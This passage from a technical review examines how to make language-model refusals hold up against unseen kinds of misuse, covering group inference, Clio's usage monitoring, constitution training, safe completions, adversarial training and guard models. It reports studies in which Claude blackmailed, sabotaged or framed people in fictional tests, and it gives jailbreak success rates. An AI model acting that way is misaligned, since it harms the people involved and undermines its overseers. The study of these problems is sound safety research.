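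| Which clues are right | Case A, source 1 | Case A, source 2 | Case B, source 1 | Case B, source 2 | Merged data, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Purpose only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Wording only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

In case A, purpose gives the right answer for 75% of the prompts in both sources, while wording does so for 80% in one and 90% in the other. A model meant for a third source should therefore rely on purpose. In case B, wording gives the right answer for 85% of the prompts in both sources, while purpose does so for 80% in one and 70% in the other, so the model should rely on wording. Once the sources are merged, the two cases produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell them apart without more information, but a source label on each prompt would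 make the difference obvious.

Lin and colleagues tested this with two sets of coloured digits built in the same way. In the first, shape was the stable clue, and in the second, colour was. These are the accuracies on test data in which the unstable clue had become misleading:

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
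| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the clue an ordinary model relies on more is the unstable one. This is true for the first set but not the second, and the developer could not detect the error from the training data.

The proof means that the success of group inference depends on an assumption from outside the data. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) propose two such assumptions for graph data, such as molecules, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* One is that every unstable clue varies between the training environments. The other is that one of the two clues, stable or unstable, is always stronger. They argue that this removes the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' example. However, in both cases above, wording is the stronger clue in both sources, so a developer would still have to know whether the stronger clue is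 the stable one. Chen and colleagues' own method relies on an assistant model that is sensitive to changes between environments, much as EIIL needs a reference model that has learned the shortcut.

Lin and colleagues instead use extra information about each example, *Z*, such as when or where it was collected. They prove that their method, ZIN, identifies the stable clues if *Z* meets two conditions. In both, *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *ρ*(*Z*) is a division of the data based on *Z*.

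- **The stable clues must leave nothing for *Z* to add.** If *X*ᵥ stands for all the stable clues, then *H*(*Y* | *X*ᵥ, *ρ*(*Z*)) = *H*(*Y* | *X*ᵥ) for every division.
- ***Z* must expose every unstable clue.** For each unstable clue *X*ₛ, some division must make *H*(*Y* | *X*ₛ, *ρ*(*Z*)) smaller than *H*(*Y* | *X*ₛ) by at least some fixed positive amount.

In case A, the source label meets both conditions. Once we know what a request's purpose suggests, also knowing its source doesn't help us predict whether it is harmful. But if we know only the wording, learning the source reduces the uncertainty from about 0.610 to 0.595 bits, because wording is more reliable in one source than in the other. This small reduction could be hard to detect in a small dataset.

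Under some further technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues show that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for their method. A division based on the labels breaks the first condition, because it can make even a stable clue look unstable. EIIL can produce such a division, since it can put each example in either environment.

### Labels from a language model

A developer can get outside information by asking a language model to label the prompts. The model gets no information about a prompt beyond its text, but it interprets that text using its pretraining and the written taxonomy in its instructions. It may label requests for fake invoices and for fake job offers both as fraud, even if a clustering algorithm would separate them.

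Labelling prompts with a language model recovers known categories more directly than JTT, EIIL or clustering, because the model can give each prompt a category that people already understand. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to find the rare categories in their data. A language model can also split a broad category by suggesting narrower ones from a sample of prompts, then sorting the rest into them.

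Even a low error rate can make most of the labels for a rare category wrong. Suppose 60 of 10,000 prompts concern exam cheating, and a labeller correctly identifies 54 of them but also gives that label to 1% of the other 9,940. Only 35% of the roughly 153 prompts in the resulting group concern exam cheating, so group DRO would put extra weight on a group made up mostly of other subjects. Having a person or a better model check those 153 prompts would correct most of the errors and take little work.

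The best kind of label depends on the training method. Group DRO can use harm categories such as malware, as long as there are also groups of harmless prompts. Harm categories are a bad choice for a method like ZIN because only harmful prompts would have the label "malware", so the label would reveal that a prompt is harmful and break the first condition. The subject of a request, such as computer security, is a better choice because harmful and harmless prompts can share it. Subjects might also expose some shortcuts, since the word "kill" is a much less reliable sign of harm in questions about computing than in questions about people.

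Two of Lin and colleagues' experiments support this advice, although neither involved refusals. In one, a model classified land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data and was tested on Africa, which wasn't in the training data. ZIN was 66.1% accurate when *Z* was location and 62.5% when it was climate. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover. In the other, the model had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was misleadingly correlated with gender. With one other attribute as *Z*, such as whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven attributes it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM when it had the gender labels. A developer should therefore probably ask for several labels per prompt, such as its subject, tone and setting.

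Such labels probably would not fully meet the conditions for refusals. The first condition is that, given the stable signs of harm, a request's subject provides no further information about whether the request is harmful. Copyright requests may violate this condition, because the same request can be harmless for an old novel and harmful for a new one. The second condition is that the labels expose every shortcut, including ones nobody has noticed.

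The labeller may also have the same blind spots as the model being trained, especially if the two had similar pretraining data or come from the same developer. For example, the labeller might classify a manager's request to guess which staff want to join a union as "workplace communication", and the model being trained might answer it helpfully. Suppose each model fails to recognise 10% of harmful requests. Both would miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if their blind spots were identical.

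A written taxonomy can make this worse, because the labeller may force an unfamiliar harm into a listed category, as models did in the ProGuard tests. Asking the labeller to describe in its own words who might be harmed, and how, would avoid this.

### Finding new misuse in usage data

Real conversations can include kinds of misuse that nobody put in the training data. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns in conversations with its model, Claude. It works in five steps:

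1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done.
2. A text encoder converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. A language model gives each cluster a title and a description.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad headings.
5. People browse the result and investigate clusters that look suspicious.

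To check Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the correct broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Another check compared the average concern score that Claude gave each cluster's conversations with the share that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Tamkin and colleagues used disagreements between the two measures to look for mistakes in the classifiers. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs. But a harm that both measures miss would score low on both, so this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

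Clio has found real misuse, including a network of automated accounts that generated spam for search engines. Only the pattern across accounts revealed the abuse. Better refusal training might not have helped, since none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy already banned. The other cases Tamkin and colleagues describe also involved things Anthropic already prohibited, such as sexual role-play and reselling access to Claude. These cases show that clustering can find unexpected forms of known misuse, but none is a clear example of a new harm category.

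Rare misuse is especially hard to find this way. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a new kind of harm, a sample of a million will contain about ten. For general research, Clio discards small clusters to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio's summaries could leak private information, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum cluster size. Anthropic doesn't apply this minimum in safety investigations, but the ten conversations might still be merged into a larger cluster, as small groups often were in Sohoni and colleagues' experiments. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

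A reviewer also has to recognise the harm. A cluster titled "analyse staff messages for signs of low morale" could contain both ordinary management and the surveillance of union supporters, and a reviewer with thousands of clusters to browse might not open it. The reviewer would be more likely to notice the surveillance if the summaries recorded whom each request might affect as well as what the user wanted.

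The 94% figure doesn't measure how often a system like Clio helps reviewers find a harm they weren't looking for. A developer could measure this by hiding artificial conversations about an unusual harm in a large sample of real ones, without telling the reviewers what the harm is. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden conversations would show roughly how common a new kind of misuse has to be before reviewers notice it.

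## Training methods that do not depend on a list of harms

Until someone notices a new kind of misuse, a developer can rely only on safeguards that work without examples of it. The four main candidates are teaching the model the reasons behind its rules, judging its answers instead of the requests, training it on a wider range of prompts, and adding a guard model that can take on new rules quickly.

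All four methods have done well in some unfamiliar situations. But none of the experiments below removed a harm category from a chat model's refusal training and then tested whether the model still refused requests in that category.

| Method | What was unfamiliar in the test | Did training leave out a harm category? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from principles | Situations in which the model itself could misbehave | No |
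| Judging the answer | Real requests, many with unclear intent | No |
| Generated training prompts | New wording for known harms | No |
| Trick questions | Disguised harmful requests | No |
| Adaptable guard models | New policies, and domains added one at a time | Only until the guard received a policy or examples |

### Reasoning from written principles

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it to train o1 and o3, which reason in writing before they answer. In the first stage, which is much like GPT-5's supervised stage, the model learns to reason from a safety specification that it can no longer see. According to Yuan and colleagues, a judge model filters out unsafe answers before this training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

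The model therefore learns the content of the rules as well as the right response to each prompt. This could help with an unseen harm that an existing rule covers. For example, OpenAI forbids help with finding or revealing other people's private or sensitive information. A model that had learned this rule might refuse to guess which staff want to join a union, even if no training prompt mentioned unions. But each specification belongs to a harm category, and the model has no rule to apply to a harm outside those categories. Deliberative alignment seems to reduce the need for examples more than the need for a list of harms.

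*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The previous constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judging each situation, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic argues that thoroughly explaining its intentions and the reasons behind them makes training more likely to produce good values.

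A reason can cover cases that a prohibition misses. A ban on stalking covers only stalking, but one reason for the ban is that secret monitoring exposes people to harm they can't guard against. That reason also applies to a manager who wants to secretly monitor employees to identify union supporters.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations help, although they studied the model's own misconduct rather than its response to misuse. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of training data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

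| Added training data | Amount | Average misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good conduct and more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% supports Anthropic's argument. In both cases the model was trained on examples of good conduct in situations much like the test, but in the second the training answers more often discussed ethics and values. To get those answers, the researchers added instructions to the prompt and removed them before training. The instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the discussion of ethics and values may not explain the whole difference.

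The advice data is more relevant to unfamiliar harms. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the test the model has to act, using software tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on close copies of the test did not improve scores on held-out measures. But the test's theme was not entirely new to the model, because the users in the advice data could reach their goals by breaking norms or evading oversight.

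The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents contained no demonstrations of how to answer a user, so a model can learn something about good conduct from descriptions alone.

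None of these rates measures over-refusal. A model that has learned the reason for a rule might refuse fewer harmless requests, because it can detect when the reason doesn't apply. But it might also apply a broad reason too widely and refuse, for instance, to help with any analysis of staff morale.

The main objection to this approach is that a principle helps only if the model recognises that it applies to a new case. Blackmail is obviously wrong, so these tests provide little evidence about harms that are hard to recognise. For example, a manager may ask only for a summary of "engagement risks" in staff messages. To apply a principle about secret monitoring, the model would have to consider the people who wrote the messages and what the manager might do to them. In Vasisht and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o often failed to apply an instruction about a concept to its sub-concepts, even though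 those cases were much simpler.

If the model, when asked, classifies the request as outside the principle, more training on the principle's wording probably won't help. The training data needs to include examples of what the principle covers.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores. The model may answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. This method could help with unfamiliar misuse because an answer can be plainly dangerous even when the user's purpose is unclear.

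Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts with four answers to each. The safe-completion model's answers were safer than the refusal-trained model's when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the request was clearly harmless or clearly malicious.

The prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and sensitive information. Safety improved or stayed the same in most categories. The larger gains were on illicit requests with unclear intent and on malicious requests for hate speech. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

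OpenAI also asked people to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The raters did not see the company's policy, so their judgements didn't depend on its list of harms. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

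There was no sign that safe-completion training increased over-refusal. Helpfulness rose slightly on clearly harmless prompts, where a refusal gets the lowest score. On 620 prompts about biological risks, some of them harmless, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

However, all four categories had written specifications that OpenAI used in training, so the results don't show what happens when a category has none. The reward could even teach the model to comply with harmful requests that the specifications miss. Suppose the manager's request appears in the training data, and the privacy specification covers addresses and medical records but not union membership. The grader gives a full answer a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, for a reward of 0.9. A polite refusal with a safe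 alternative might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favor helping the manager.

A grader that assessed harm without a specification might avoid this. Yuan and colleagues used such a grader, which was not given the content policy, to rate unsafe answers by how bad their consequences could be and how likely those consequences were. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

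OpenAI used this grader only for evaluation. A developer who used it for training would depend less on a list of harms but would give the grader the wide discretion that Mu and colleagues warned about. The grader would also have to recognise the harm to the staff, so the objection to principles also applies to judging answers.

### Generating more varied prompts

A developer can also generate training prompts that nobody on the team would have written. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from harmful answers and work backwards:

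1. A language model generates many prompts that could plausibly lead to each harmful answer.
2. The developer keeps the prompts that most reliably get harmful answers from the model that needs training.
3. The developer trains that model to refuse them, even after small changes to its internal representation of the prompt that make refusal as unlikely as possible.
4. A penalty discourages changes in its responses to ordinary prompts.

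The table compares this with adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts, which uses only the third and fourth steps. The test covered 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and five kinds of attack, including plain requests repeated many times. The attack on a behaviour counted as successful if any of the five kinds worked.

| Model and training | Attack succeeded | Answered harmless prompts (XSTest) |
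|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed prompts | 88% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, generated prompts | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed prompts | 93% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, generated prompts | 18% | 46% |

The generated prompts gave much better protection against attacks, but both models answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts. Llama's answer rate fell just as much with fixed prompts, so most of the drop probably comes from adversarial training itself. Milder settings preserved more helpfulness but gave less protection.

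Training on generated prompts protected against plain requests about as well as training on fixed ones. Repeated plain requests worked for 33% of the behaviours on the original Llama model, for 2% after training on generated prompts, and for none after training on fixed prompts.

The theory behind the method also shows why it may not help with an unseen harm. Suppose the loss on any example is at most *M*, and *ε* is the average difference, from 0 to 1, between the generated prompts for a harmful answer and the real ones. Then the expected loss on generated prompts differs from the expected loss on real prompts by at most

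2*Mε*.

If *M* is 1 and *ε* is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But this bound assumes that the harmful answers used are representative of those people seek. In the experiment they came from HarmBench, a fixed list. The method produces new wording for requests for the harms on that list, but if no answer on it identifies union supporters, the method won't generate prompts for one, however good the generator is.

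### Training on trick questions

Another way to widen the training data is to use questions that mostly have nothing to do with safety. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese online forum. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that bases its answer only on the short distance will recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

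Each model received only a question and generated an answer. A copy of the model also received a note explaining the trick, and training moved the model's word probabilities towards the copy's. Some models also had ordinary safety fine-tuning on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,500 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks of harmful requests, many of them disguised. These are averages of their results:

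| Added training | Harmful or controversial answers | Refused harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 53.3% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 41.4% | 8.5% |

Training on trick questions alone helped about as much as training on safety examples alone, and it reduced refusals of harmless prompts. Combining the two worked best but slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Trick questions helped less when added to a stronger safety method, lowering the average rate of harmful or controversial answers from 17.4% to 15.1% and refusals of harmless prompts from 4.2% to 3.1%.

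These results come from one training run per model. About 1% of the trick questions were related to safety, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing them. They also didn't deliberately leave any harm category out of the safety examples, so the disguise was the unfamiliar part of the test.

In their written reasoning, models trained on both trick questions and safety identified the requested action and its target about as often as models with safety training alone. But they were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to decide how to respond based on a safety rule before they began to plan a harmful answer. Training on trick questions therefore seems to help models act on rules they already know, but it may not help them recognise a harm they have never learned to see as harmful.

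Wang and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. It bounds the error rate on a disguised request by the sum of two terms. The first is the share of plain requests that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right, and the second depends on how much the disguise changes the model's internal representation. Training on trick questions can reduce the second term if the disguise resembles the tricks. A plainly worded request has no disguise, so the second term is zero and the theory gives no reason to expect trick questions to help.

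A leave-one-category-out test of models trained with and without trick questions would check this directly.

### Guard models that accept new rules

A guard model can block a new kind of misuse without any change to the chat model. But ordinary guard models depend on their own lists of harms, and their performance can vary greatly between subjects. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on risks drawn from more than 150 safety policies in eight fields. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5 on cybersecurity, but 36 to 40 on rules for human resources and about 5 on rules from the EU's AI Act. Granite Guardian 3B scored between 64 and 90 in every field, so such low scores aren't inevitable.

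Retraining a guard to cover more harms can damage its performance on old ones. Kang and colleagues found that newer versions of guard models covered more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, try to avoid this by dividing the work between small guard models called experts. Their system, RouteGuard, works like this:

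1. A router reads the conversation and decides which experts should check it, if any.
2. Each chosen expert looks only for harms in its own field, such as cybersecurity.
3. If no expert finds a violation, or the router chooses none, the system labels the conversation safe.
4. To add a new field, the developer trains a new expert, leaves the old ones unchanged and updates the router.

Mo and colleagues added five fields one after another. RouteGuard kept its performance on specific harm categories better than single guard models that they fine-tuned on each new field in turn. This is useful evidence about how to add a harm once someone has identified it and collected data, but it doesn't show that the system can detect the harm beforehand. Until the harm is added, the router has no suitable expert to choose, and step 3 may label the request safe.

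A separate test used two datasets left out of training, which came from new sources but did not cover new kinds of harm. RouteGuard's overall F1 for naming the right harm was 53, compared with 46 for the best single model. Both had almost the same F1 for detecting unsafe conversations, about 66.

Some guard models can instead read a new policy as part of their input. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. Training made the guard's internal representations of the same case more similar across forms, so that its verdict would depend less on the form. It also penalised the guard for being more confident than its accuracy across the forms justified.

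On two benchmarks that supply their own policies, the guard's F1 rose from 4 to 65 and from 57 to 75. An F1 of 65 is not necessarily good, because a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 67 if half the cases in a test break the policy. A developer would need the false alarm rate to know how many harmless requests the guard would block.

Better confidence estimates may be more useful for unfamiliar misuse, because the developer can use them to send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. With a confidence threshold, the guard decided about 78% of the cases on one benchmark and 76% on the other, leaving the rest for review. It could still be wrong with high confidence about a harm that the policy doesn't mention. Pham and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to entirely new safety domains or policies.

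### How many examples a new harm needs

Once someone has noticed a harm, the quickest fix is to add a written description of it to a guard's policy. The developer can do this the same day, without any examples. The results for UniGuard suggest that this gives some protection, but the developer should also train the chat model, especially if the harm is hard to recognise from a short description.

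None of the experiments above measured how refusals of a new harm improve as the number of examples grows. Hu and colleagues come closest, but they varied the number of prompts for known harms. Increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama from 54% to 22%. One prompt that reliably got a harmful answer from the original model helped more than 16 that didn't. The first prompts to collect for a new harm should therefore be ones that the current model answers harmfully.

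The training method also affects how many examples are enough. Kumar and colleagues' staged easy-to-hard method achieved much more than standard DPO did with the same roughly 155 malware pairs. Those models also learned from thousands of examples of other harms, so 155 pairs might achieve much less on their own.

A few dozen to a few hundred varied prompts, each with a tailored answer, seem a reasonable first attempt. A harm the model already recognises, such as malware, may need fewer prompts than one it tends to treat as ordinary office work. The developer should include matched harmless prompts to limit over-refusal, and some of the old refusal data so that the model keeps refusing other harmful requests. Mo and colleagues used a 20% sample from all fields to update their router. If they drew it from their whole training set, the sample would have reached about 4,100 examples by the end,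 so the old data may far outnumber the new.

A better estimate would come from a leave-one-category-out test with one more stage. After training without malware prompts, the researcher would add back 10, 30, 100 and 300 of them in separate runs, each with the same number of matched harmless prompts. The results would show how quickly refusals improve and whether over-refusal also rises. Repeating the test for worker surveillance would show how much the results depend on the type of harm.

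Testing the repair also requires new prompts. If a model refuses 59 independent harmful prompts in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 5% of such requests. To show with the same confidence that it refuses fewer than 5% of harmless requests, the model must answer 59 independent harmless prompts in a row. If only 100 good examples of the new harm exist, more than half of them may have to go into the test rather than the training data.
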